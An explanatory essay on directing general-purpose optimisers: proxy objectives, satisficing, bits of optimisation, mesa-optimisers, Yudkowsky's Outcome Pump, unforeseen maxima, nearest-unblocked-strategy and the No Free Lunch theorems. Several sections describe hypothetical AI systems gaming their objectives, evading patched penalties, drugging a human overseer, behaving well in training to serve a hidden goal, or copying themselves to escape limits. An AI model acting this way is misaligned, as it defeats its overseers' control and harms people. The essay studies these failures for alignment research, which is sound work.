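# Directing a general-purpose optimiser: specifying its goal and controlling its unpredictable results

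## What a general-purpose optimiser is

An optimiser is a process that searches a set of options for one that scores high on a given function. Examples include a satellite navigation system and the training algorithm that sets the weights of a neural network. Most optimisers do a single job, but a general-purpose optimiser accepts any scoring function its user supplies, so the same machine could plan a delivery round or design a bridge. The Open University's course *Machines, minds and computers* defines an optimisation problem as finding the best solution among alternatives, and adds that the founders of symbolic AI regarded certain kinds of intelligent thought as this sort of search. It is difficult for the user to write a function that gives the highest score to the option they want, and they usually cannot tell beforehand which option will score highest.

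A small example has all the parts. A courier's van serves ten customers in a fixed order, and on the way to each customer the driver can take either of two roads. That makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes, which form the set of options, $X$. The firm writes a function $f$ that gives every route a number, say minus the minutes of driving, so that quicker routes score higher. This function is the objective. A search procedure looks through routes and scores and returns one route. If it returns the very best, that route is the argmax of $f$:

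$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x)$$

A general-purpose optimiser takes both $X$ and $f$ as inputs. The firm could use the same optimiser to minimise litres of fuel instead of minutes, and get a different route.

The firm's full goal is harder to write down. It wants the parcels to arrive soon and undamaged, it wants to keep its driver, and it would rather not have a van in the lane beside the school when the children are arriving. The score doesn't account for the lane, so if driving through it saves two minutes, the best-scoring route may well do so. An optimiser that returns this route is working correctly. Minutes of driving are a proxy, an objective that stands in for the intended goal but differs from it somewhere. The firm can bring its goal into the search by changing $f$ or removing routes from $X$, but it has to think of the lane first.

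Carelessness is only part of the reason why people end up with proxies. The economist Herbert Simon, in his Nobel lecture of 1978, recalled a field study he made in 1934–35 of the public playgrounds in Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two heads seemed to agree about the aims of the programme, yet they argued continually over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. His textbooks said they should compare the marginal return on each. They couldn't, because nobody had a measurable function connecting the spending to the aims. So the public works man judged a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, and the recreation man judged it as a place where children could play with adult help. Simon's general claim was that people who cannot connect a goal to their actions will judge those actions by some lesser goal that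 they can connect. If he is right, almost anyone who has to score options is working with a proxy, and much then depends on how hard the search pushes on it. (Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once it is the target, is about this pressure.)

### Maximising and satisficing

Simon's 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the "economic man" of traditional economics as someone who knows and can compute enough to work out which action reaches the highest attainable point on his scale of preferences. Simon's alternative was satisficing, in which the chooser decides how good an option ought to be, searches, and takes the first option that meets that standard.

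If the firm accepts any route under 40 minutes and 64 of the 1,024 qualify, a satisficer that tries routes in random order will find one after about 16 tries on average. A maximiser has to establish that no other route is better than the one it returns. The distinction can blur, because in Simon's account aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. He allowed that a chooser whose aspirations adjust this way might, in the long run, do as well as an optimal one once the effort of searching is counted.

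Simon's reason for all this was the amount of computation required, not a worry that the objective might be wrong. But one of his examples shows that even a perfect search finds a solution that is optimal only with respect to $f$. With Holt, Modigliani and Muth, he studied how a company should smooth its production when demand fluctuates. The general problem took too much computation to solve, so they assumed that every cost function was quadratic, which makes the best decision rule linear and easy to calculate. The rule was optimal in the simplified world but, as Simon put it, at best satisfactory in the real one.

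Satisficing doesn't fix a bad objective either, since the first route it finds under 40 minutes may be the one past the school. It does remove the systematic pull towards extreme scores. The order of search determines which of the 64 routes it returns.

### Optimisation power in bits

It helps to have a unit for how hard a process selects. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that needs only a preference ordering over outcomes and a way to measure how large a set of outcomes is. For a finite set one can simply count. Take the outcome the process achieved, count all the outcomes at least as good, and compare that number with the total:

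$$\text{bits}(x) = \log_2 \frac{|X|}{|\{y \in X : f(y) \ge f(x)\}|}$$

If no two routes tie, returning the best of the 1,024 is 10 bits of optimisation, one for each fork in the road. Returning the 32nd best is 5 bits. The satisficer with 64 acceptable routes achieves at least 4 bits. Picking the best of 32 routes drawn at random gives about 5 bits, and each further bit requires roughly doubling the number of draws. Yudkowsky uses the logarithm because the raw odds soon become unwieldy. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

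The number of bits depends on whose ranking the formula uses. Ranking by travel time gives the route past the school the full 10 bits. If the firm ranked all 1,024 routes by what it cares about and this one came 900th, it would score about 0.2 bits.

A known weakness of the measure is that it depends on how one counts the options. Adding about a million absurd routes to the list, each with a detour through the next county, raises the score of the same best route to 20 bits, even though the search has not improved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, which describes what would probably happen if nobody optimised. It calculates the bits from the default probability of doing at least this well. If drivers would take the best route one day in four without an optimiser, an optimiser that finds it contributes 2 bits. The absurd detours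 no longer affect the score, because no driver would take them. But somebody has to supply the default, and a commenter on MacDermott's post argues that working out the right one is the entire problem, since it already contains most of what makes a task easy or hard.

Bits also don't measure how difficult a task is. In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter named Toby compares two tasks whose output is a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who can see the short program that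 solves it, and that it would be the harder one for a searcher trying random strings against a black-box test. His reply seems a fair defence of bits as a measure of how small a target is, but it also implies that they don't show how much effort or cleverness the search involved.

The formula ignores the size of differences too. The second best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott tried weighting outcomes by how far their utility exceeds that of the worst one, but found that adding a single terrible outcome with zero probability could make the result arbitrarily low. He did not find a version he was happy with. In practice, the measure is best justified when the set-up supplies the default, as when someone draws $n$ answers from a fixed language model and keeps the one that scores highest.

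### Four ways to search

Exhaustive search scores every option and keeps the best, so it always finds the argmax. It is the sensible method for 1,024 routes, but each extra customer doubles the work. With fifty customers, a computer that checked a million routes a second would need about 36 years. Similarly, a player can consider every possibility in noughts and crosses but not in draughts.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of options, makes altered copies, sometimes combines parts of two, and discards the low scorers. For example, a new route might take its first five roads from one existing route and its last five from another. The method needs only a score for each option, so it suits problems where the user can test an option but has no formula for improving it. It isn't guaranteed to find the best option.

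Gradient descent works on options described by continuous numbers. It uses the slope of the score to calculate which small change to the numbers would improve the score fastest, makes that change, and repeats. It is called descent because by convention it lowers a measure of error, which is equivalent to raising a score. A choice between two roads has no slope, but one could replace each of the ten choices with a probability of turning left and adjust those probabilities. People train neural networks with gradient descent because using the slope lets it tune enormous numbers of parameters at once. It can also stop where every small change makes the score worse, even though a large one would improve it.

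In search guided by a language model, the model proposes candidates, often as computer programs, and a separate verifier checks and scores them. The user can then show the best ones to the model when asking for the next batch. Newell and Simon (1976) said in their Turing Award lecture that a system with limited resources shows intelligence to the extent that it generates actual solutions early in its search. A model that has learned from a great deal of human work can plausibly help with this. For the van, it might start with routes along the main roads, or write a short program that predicts traffic.

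These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and in where they get stuck, but none of them corrects for a score that leaves out the lane beside the school. A language model might avoid school lanes because people generally do, but if one of its candidates uses the lane and is two minutes faster, the selection step will keep it.

### Optimised systems and optimising systems

When a search chooses among programs or neural networks, the one it returns may itself be an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimiser" only for a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Its standard counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search, because a human designer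 did the searching. In the courier's case, a navigation device that recalculates the route at every junction is an optimiser, while a printed card showing the best route is only an optimised object.

On this definition, behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimiser. A neural network trained to plan routes might have learned many rules of thumb, or it might run something like a planning algorithm internally, and the two could give identical directions. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and a network of the second kind a mesa-optimiser.

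The distinction matters because a mesa-optimiser has its own objective, found by training rather than written by a programmer. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same training score, and would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. Outer alignment is the problem of closing any gap between the intended goal and the objective the programmers wrote, while inner alignment concerns any gap between that written objective and the one the trained system pursues. The argument is conceptual, and the planning networks the paper cites had search built in by their designers. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

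### Answers and agents

A different distinction concerns what happens to the output. Some optimisers are boxes that return an answer and stop: a dispatcher reads the route, notices the school, and crosses it out. Others are agents, which act, observe the result and act again. An agent's options are policies, rules that say what to do in each situation, and there are many more of them. If the van hears at every fork whether the traffic is clear or jammed, and may choose its road accordingly, the 1,024 routes become $4^{10}$, or about a million, policies. (AIXI, a mathematical idealisation, is an agent of this kind that can face any computable environment.)

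An agent's score also depends on everything its actions cause. If an agent managed the firm's bookings for a year, with the objective of minimising minutes driven per parcel, turning away distant customers would improve its score. A box that returned a plan for the whole year would be no safer if the firm carried out the plan unread. The protection comes from a person reading and understanding the output before it takes effect.

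### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) granted that humans can in principle work out what their machines are doing, but argued that they may do so only long after the machines have finished. He pointed to draughts programs that learned from their own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules could win on points at the cost of national survival. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, and its actions cannot be undone, Wiener wanted its users to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose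 which we really desire".

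## The Outcome Pump: why stated wishes leave things out

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, to show how hard it is to meet Wiener's condition. The device brings about whatever its user specifies, within the laws of physics, and has no understanding of the user. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless the specified outcome occurs. The user controls it with a "future function", which sets the probability of a reset for each outcome.

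Suppose outcome $o$ would ordinarily happen with probability $p(o)$ and has reset probability $r(o)$. History reruns until some outcome escapes the reset, so the probability that the user ends up with $o$ is

$$P(o) = \frac{p(o)\,(1 - r(o))}{\sum_{o'} p(o')\,(1 - r(o'))}$$

If heads has a 99% chance of reset and tails 1%, the odds on a fair coin go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. To get a large amount of something, the user makes the reset probability fall as the amount rises. The pump is therefore a general-purpose optimiser, and the future function is its objective. Its strength is limited because the time machine breaks down if the user asks for something too improbable. If it broke down once in a trillion runs, the pump could supply roughly 40 bits of optimisation.

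### The burning building

In the story, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern matching. The user holds up a photograph of her, selects her whole body, and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far enough from the centre to make the reset probability very low.

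The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which is meant to exclude outcomes the user would hate. Every future function gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to futures in which the user presses it. The pump can still produce a hated outcome if the user never presses the button, as when a burning beam falls and kills them while they are reaching for it.

The obvious repair is to forbid explosions by resetting any future in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. Now the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A longer wish could add that the walls must not crumble, since she would then no longer be inside a building, and that rescuers must not wait for the fire to burn out and then collect her body. Each clause removes one bad future that the user has thought of, but none requires her to be alive.

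Requiring that helps a great deal, but she could still survive with terrible burns. If the user adds her health, a giant purple monster might seize her and leave her traumatised. (Yudkowsky admits that this strains the rule about physics.) If the user adds her state of mind, a wormhole might put her on a desert island, away from everyone she knows. After that, the difficulty is mostly in weighing her life against other losses. Most people would rather keep the family dog but would accept its death to save her. They would not accept the death of a stranger. Would they accept the death of a convicted murderer who was trying to save her? Does it matter if she has a terminal illness and would die in eighteen months anyway? A complete future function must cover all of these cases, and the user can't tell beforehand which ones will matter.

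Some of the damage comes from choosing a distance to maximise. Suppose a rescue that leaves her 30 metres away has a one in ten chance of happening anyway, and an explosion that throws her 100 metres has a one in a million chance. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the future function makes a run more than 100,000 times as likely to escape the reset at 100 metres as at 30. If the user had asked only that she be outside, with certain reset otherwise, the formula would reduce to ordinary conditional probability, and she would probably leave in whichever way was likeliest to begin with. A gas main explosion would then be improbable, but she might still fall or jump from a window, which is a fairly common way out of a burning building. The wish leaves out things the user cares about, and it also strongly favours extreme outcomes, which makes the omission much worse.

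A neighbour who heard someone shout "Get my mother out!" would not think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky argues that the wish sounds safe because people don't even consider plans they would rate as extremely bad, so they don't notice that their words allow such plans. In his one real example, some early biologists expected selection for small subpopulations to produce animals that restrained their own breeding. When experimenters enforced this kind of selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. In hindsight, it is easy to see why cannibals would outbreed animals that held back.

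He also thinks that patching the wish is the wrong approach. People reject a plan that would blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die, not because they have a stored rule against it. A user who tries to write down the result of every such judgement in advance is building an enormous lookup table, like someone who programs a chess computer by entering a move for every possible position.

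### Unforeseen maxima

Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky was a main contributor, has names for the patterns in this story. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes the basic mistake. A programmer has an objective $U$ and an intended goal $V$. The programmer considers a set of policies $\Pi_N$, finds that $\pi_1$ has the highest expected $U$ among them, and is glad, because $\pi_1$ is also good for $V$. The machine searches a larger set $\Pi_M$:

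$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi_N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_1, \qquad \underset{\pi \in \Pi_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

The programmer may have reasoned perfectly about $\Pi_N$. The error is in assuming that the best policy there is also the best in $\Pi_M$.

Arbital's example is a talk that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compression of sensory data over time, meaning how much it shortens its description of what it has observed. He expected this to motivate science and art, since a good theory compresses a lot of observations. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could score better by building a device that encrypts a long run of ones or zeros with a random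 key and later reveals the key. A million encrypted zeros look like random digits and hardly compress at all. Once the AI has the key, it might be able to describe them all in a few hundred bits, and it can repeat this process indefinitely without learning anything about the universe.

Nobody has run this experiment, and the example shows only that an expert can miss such a policy when thinking about his own proposal. Testing may not expose it either. If the machine cannot carry out $\pi_0$ during development, it follows $\pi_1$ and seems to work well until it has more options.

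### Why the maximum tends to be strange

An unforeseen maximum could be harmless. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* adds the hypothesis that for most objectives anyone might write, the maximum is at a weird extreme. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, had suggested training an AI to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiling faces. If each face uses an amount $m$ of the available matter $M$, the number of faces is $M/m$, which is highest when $m$ is as small as possible. The goal didn't specify the size of the faces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed more generally that maximising some variables tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

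Limiting the objective doesn't necessarily help. Suppose someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron that holds four buckets of water. If the score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The user might then award 1 point for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. A machine that maximises its expected score could still flood the room, because pouring in more water and making copies of itself as backup might raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%. A satisficer would instead accept any plan with an expected score above 0.999. Flooding the room also meets that threshold, and if the part of the machine that proposes plans favours it for some other reason, such as taking up less disk space, no later step will reject it.

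The blog post *Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* gives a more extreme version of the cauldron example. It scores worlds by the probability that a particular glass is full of water. Worlds that score near the maximum include ones where the AI has taken over the galaxy, found the place least exposed to astronomical accidents, and built a megastructure there to keep the glass full. The post considers eight proposed fixes and rejects them all.

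Three of these concern the function itself. First, developers could stop using functions to specify goals, but the post argues that deep learning depends on them and that a system built without them would not be competitive. Second, they could write a longer function that captures what they really mean. But filling a glass affects everything nearby at least slightly, so "affect nothing else" is impossible to satisfy, and "affect everything else only a little" can also be maximised in strange ways. A limit on planning time might lead the system to copy its own code without the limit. Third, they could train a network to produce the function, but they would have no reliable feedback on the function's scores outside the training data.

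The other five are to keep humans heavily involved, to set several AIs against one another, to build no powerful AI, to build one just strong enough to stop the others, or to make people smarter first. The post's objections to these concern power and competition among developers, and are much more debatable than its point about maxima. In the comments, one reader pointed out that finding the maximum of a function is often hard and that a full glass would seem to complete the task. The post's author agreed that many global maxima are out of reach, and restated the risk as an overlap between bad outcomes that score well and strategies the AI can carry out, which is a weaker claim than the title's and easier to defend.

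### Patches and their neighbours

The window in Yudkowsky's story is an example of what Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes. When someone adds a penalty to exclude a bad plan, the new best plan is the most similar one that escapes the penalty. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains, the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the original objective. The penalty leaves that objective in place, so similar plans will usually score highly for the same reason.

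Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for doing that. It switches to cocaine, and when they penalise every prohibited drug, it starts researching a new one. They then penalise it for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, so it plans instead to have a separate machine administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. Eventually it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Then the AI becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it finds a way to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

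This is likely only when three conditions hold. The system searches for anything that meets its criterion, the domain is too rich for the programmers to list every relevant neighbour, and they lack an exact definition of what they value in it. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because one can check all nine squares. Chess is far too large to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so it needs no series of patches. Much ordinary engineering is presumably closer to these games than to human happiness.

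A commenter named Paul agreed about the pattern, but thought any design of the form "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" was so plainly doomed that reasonable people would work on other designs. In his view, a researcher who dismisses the problem may only mean that advanced systems won't pursue explicitly written goals at all.

### What the complexity claim says

These examples rest on the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that produces them is long. Yudkowsky grants that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make about the burning building, since a brain is finite, but argues that the message would be long. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the thesis as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences." A meta solution finds out what people want, for instance by learning from examples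 or asking questions. The thesis is that no short goal written down directly by programmers would, when pursued, reliably achieve enough of what people value.

Arbital derives it from three propositions. The first is that human values consist of many independent facts. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake includes life, health, friendship, freedom, beauty and adventure, which don't seem to reduce to one another. A little more freedom may make people a little happier, but a powerful optimiser that maximised only happiness would not need freedom to achieve its goal if it could produce happy brains directly.

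The second proposition is that no clever principle compresses the list. Part of the support is a counting argument: very few 1,000-byte strings can be described in 990 bytes or less. Arbital gives the fraction as less than 1 in 1,024, but that is the bound for saving ten bits, and for ten bytes it is nearer 1 in $2^{80}$. The argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values are not random, so it mainly places the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a simple principle. Arbital concedes that there is no central demonstration that all such proposals must fail.

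The argument seems to depend mostly on the third proposition, fragility. According to Arbital, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness could achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%, for example if the missing part was the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it. Complexity alone implies only that a short objective omits something. The omission is disastrous only if the omitted feature matters a great deal and the optimiser's actions affect it. Formal models of omitted features try to capture this relation.

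The thesis is compatible with a machine being able to understand human values. Even a pump with a perfect model of the user's mind would throw the mother into the air if the future function depended only on distance.

### What language models change

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made part of this problem easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. He distinguished a machine that understands human values internally from a function that people can query for a readable rating of an outcome. He did not claim that they had predicted AI would fail to understand people. He thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, at least in text, and that developers could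 soon use such a model as the "human value function" that had been so hard to write. He stated explicitly that this would not make an AI care about the function.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that he had always been talking about preferences. Another commenter tried to reconcile his view with Barnett's. In the commenter's summary, Yudkowsky holds that complex values are a small target that training won't hit by chance, and Barnett holds that programmers now have a very short message that points to that target, which is an instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary.

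One objection was that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves much. The reply was that a stranger lacks the context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, while a model built into the system could have all the context and keep up. A second objection was that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because they lead it to make mistakes, but doesn't do the same for wrong preferences. A critic said that training penalises whatever the trainers choose, including bad behaviour. The reply was that an AI with some unrelated goal might behave well throughout training because it had worked out that this served its goal. This is the inner alignment problem from the previous section, and neither side had evidence that settled it.

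In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his original essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as a claim about what a superintelligence could not predict or understand. He said its point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, which bears on what one would have to get an AI to want. Barnett replied below the essay that he had never read it that way and did not dispute the parable itself. He argued that, given a legible function, one only has to make an AI care about that function, which is simple to point to, rather than about something complex. Yudkowsky responded that such a function has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, for instance, an AI might find that drugging the person also gets the button pressed.

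The Outcome Pump is a useful test here because it has no inner alignment problem and pursues exactly the function it receives. Suppose the user replaced distance with a language model's rating of a written description of each future. The explosion, the broken neck and the burns would surely all get terrible ratings, which seems to solve much of the problem in the original story. But the pump would now look for the future with the highest rating, and that rating is itself a proxy. Arbital warns that the maximum of a big, complicated learned function may also be somewhere nobody foresaw. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an average person, which is reassuring for ordinary rescues but less so for the single highest-rated future that physics allows. Using the model only to reset futures it rates as bad would demand much less of it.

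### When a penalty is enough

A more direct reply to the stories about genies is that they stop too early. Each patch might make the harmful route harder or less rewarding, in which case adding patches is more like debugging than playing a hopeless game. The user only needs the best remaining harmful plan to score lower than a harmless one, which doesn't require closing every loophole.

One can write down when this happens. Let $G$ be the amount by which the harmful plan's expected score exceeds the harmless plan's before any penalty. Let $C$ be the penalty, and let $q_h$ and $q_s$ be the probabilities that the harmful and the harmless plan trigger it. The harmless plan wins if

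$$(q_h - q_s)\,C > G$$

With the uncapped cauldron, where each bucket is worth a point, flooding the room gains 3,996 points over filling the cauldron properly, and a penalty of 100 is too small to deter it. With the capped score, the gain is only $0.9999 - 0.999 = 0.0009$, so a penalty of 0.01 is enough if flooding is at least about 9 percentage points more likely than proper filling to trigger it. Caps on the score and short deadlines can shrink the gain $G$ by many orders of magnitude, which makes them more powerful than the genie stories suggest.

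However, the harm has to trigger the penalty. In Arbital's story the heroin penalty has $q_h = 0$ for cocaine, so no value of $C$ would have been large enough. The inequality must hold for every harmful plan within reach, and the optimiser will favour the plans that the penalty covers worst. This is a reason to use broad triggers, such as a penalty for causing any human death. That penalty is crude, but it would be extremely hard to seize a country without killing anyone, so $q_h$ would be close to 1 for most plans on that scale.

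Broad triggers also catch harmless plans. Suppose a fire engine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian on its way to the building. With a penalty of a million points, sending it costs 10 points on average, and if the rescue is worth less than that, the best-scoring plan is to leave the mother inside. Raising $C$ makes this worse. (Penalties on side effects in general are an attempt to find a trigger that separates the two kinds of plan better.)

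Whether the inequality holds also depends on which plans the system can carry out. A user who has checked it for every plan available to a weak system has learned little about a stronger one, which may have plans with a larger $G$ or a smaller $q_h$. Yudkowsky's Regret Button carries an enormous penalty and would probably work in most futures that horrified the user, but it fails when a falling beam reduces $q_h$ to zero.

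## The No Free Lunch theorems: what no search method can do

Whether one optimiser outperforms another depends on the problems used to compare them. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods perform identically when averaged over every possible scoring function. In a search for a maximum, hill climbing moves to the best neighbouring option and hill descending moves to the worst, yet on this average they do equally well, and neither beats trying options at random.

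A method that does better than average on some functions must therefore do worse on others, which explains the name. General-purpose optimisers are still possible, since exhaustive search is one. Some AI researchers have used the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence, but whether their argument works depends on which functions the average includes.

### What the theorem assumes

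The set of options $X$ and the set of possible scores $Y$ are both finite. Any digital computer meets this condition, because it stores a score in a fixed number of bits. There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible scoring functions. For the courier's 1,024 routes, with scores in whole minutes from 1 to 60, this number has 1,821 digits.

The theorem applies to search methods that treat the function as a black box, such as evolutionary search. These methods pick an option, get its score, and use the results so far to pick the next one. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that use the function's internal structure, such as branch and bound, which can discard a whole group of routes because the roads they share are already too slow.

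The theorem also requires that the method never query the same option twice. Many real methods repeat queries, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct ones. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that methods which revisit options break the theorem's conditions. A method that keeps a record of the options it has queried is better than one that doesn't.

Performance can be any function of the scores the method has seen, in the order it saw them. Computing time doesn't count. If $d_m$ is a sequence of $m$ scores, the theorem for two methods $a$ and $b$ is

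$$\sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, a) = \sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, b)$$

The sum gives every function the same weight. Wolpert and Macready chose this weighting for theoretical reasons and wrote that no class of problems faced in practice will be distributed so evenly. They also extended the theorem to methods that make random choices and proved a similar one for functions that change during the search.

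### Why the averages are equal

A method that makes no random choices always tries the same first route, because it has no information yet. To produce a given sequence of scores, say 31, 45 and 28 minutes, the function must give that route 31 minutes. That score determines the next route, and the function must give that one 45. Each score in the sequence fixes the function's value at one new route and leaves all the others free, so $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions produce any given sequence of $m$ scores, whatever the method. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of methods that don't, so its average is the same.

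The scores seen so far carry no information about the rest. Among all the functions that agree with the first three scores, the fourth route takes 20 minutes exactly as often as it takes 50, so a run of quick routes along the main roads is no reason to expect the next main-road route to be quick.

### Eight functions on three points

The smallest interesting case has three options in a row, each scoring 0 or 1, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible functions. The aim is to find an option that scores 1. The table shows how many queries two simple methods need.

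| Function | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | never |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods find a 1 within one query on 4 of the functions, within two queries on 6, and within three on 7. The same is true of any other method that never queries the same point twice. Whichever point it queries first, 4 of the functions have a 1 there, and 2 of the remaining 4 have a 1 at whichever point it queries next. A method that used its second query to repeat its first would still have found a 1 on only 4 functions.

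Now suppose the searcher believes that the score never falls from left to right, which leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. Starting at the right end finds a 1 at once on three of these, starting in the middle on two, and starting at the left end on only one, so the searcher has a good reason to start on the right. If the belief were wrong and the score never rose from left to right, starting on the right would find a 1 at once on only one function in four, which is worse than picking a point at random.

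Wolpert and Macready describe this geometrically. Each method has a list of eight numbers, with a 1 for every function on which its first query succeeds and a 0 for the others. A second list gives the probability of each function. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the method's chance of succeeding on its first query. If every function has probability 1/8, both methods in the table get 1/2. If each of the four non-decreasing functions has probability 1/4, starting on the right gets 3/4 and starting on the left gets 1/4. How well a method performs depends on how closely it is aligned with the problems it meets. In their view, years of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, have produced methods aligned with the kinds of tour that researchers care about.

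### The exact condition

A set of functions is closed under permutation if rearranging the scores of any function in the set among the points always gives a function in the set. The full set of eight functions is closed under permutation, but the set of four non-decreasing ones is not, because rearranging the scores of 001 gives 010 and 100, which are not non-decreasing. Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved in 2001 that, when the functions in a set are equally likely, all non-repeating methods perform the same on it, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

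The eight functions fall into four groups by the number of 1s they contain: {000}, {001, 010, 100}, {011, 101, 110} and {111}. A closed set must contain all or none of each group, so only $2^4 - 1 = 15$ of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. On the group with a single 1, every method takes two queries on average, even though the searcher knows that the function contains exactly one 1. The reason, according to *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021), is that knowing how many of the untested options have each score still leaves every arrangement of those scores equally likely.

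The functions needn't all be equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that the theorem holds exactly when functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. For example, 000 could have half of the total probability, as long as rearrangements such as 001, 010 and 100 remained equally likely. If 001 is more likely than 100, the two methods in the table no longer have the same chance of producing the scores 1, 0, 0. Searching from the right produces them exactly when the function is 001, and searching from the left produces them exactly when it is 100.

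Igel and Toussaint also report how long the search takes. If $n$ of the options are good enough, a non-repeating method needs on average

$$\frac{|X|+1}{n+1}$$

queries to find one, averaged over all the ways of placing the $n$ options. For the courier, this gives the satisficer's 16 or so tries for an acceptable route, and 512.5 for the single best. A method that regularly finds the best route within 50 tries must be relying on some regularity in the scores.

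### An experiment with 24 query orders

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested a case only slightly larger than the table above, with four points and two possible scores, which makes 16 functions. The methods are the 24 possible orders for querying the four points, each fixed in advance regardless of the scores found. Sroka rated each order on each function by how early it first reached the minimum, from 1 for the first query down to 0 for the last.

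When all 16 functions had equal weight, the results agreed with the theorem. Sroka then built two more benchmarks from sums and differences of the same functions. On these, some query orders did consistently better than others, and the changes in the pattern of performance were statistically significant. Query order also mattered in random samples from larger spaces, and how much it mattered depended on the type of function.

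These results don't contradict the theorem, although the title calls them violations. One order can beat another on average only if the benchmark treats some rearrangements differently from others. For example, adding 1000 and 0100 gives 1100. A benchmark that includes this sum but leaves out 0011 will favour orders that start on the right, where the 0s are. The experiment shows that a seemingly harmless way of combining test problems can change which method wins. Wolpert and Macready had made a similar point when they called comparisons on a few sample problems "of limited utility".

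### Whether real problems meet the condition

Almost no sets of functions are closed under permutation. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives a formula for the fraction that are. The fraction is 15 in 255 for three points and two scores, and about $4 \times 10^{-75}$ for eight points and two scores. The closed sets might still be the ones that matter in practice, because the problems people need to solve are not a random set of functions.

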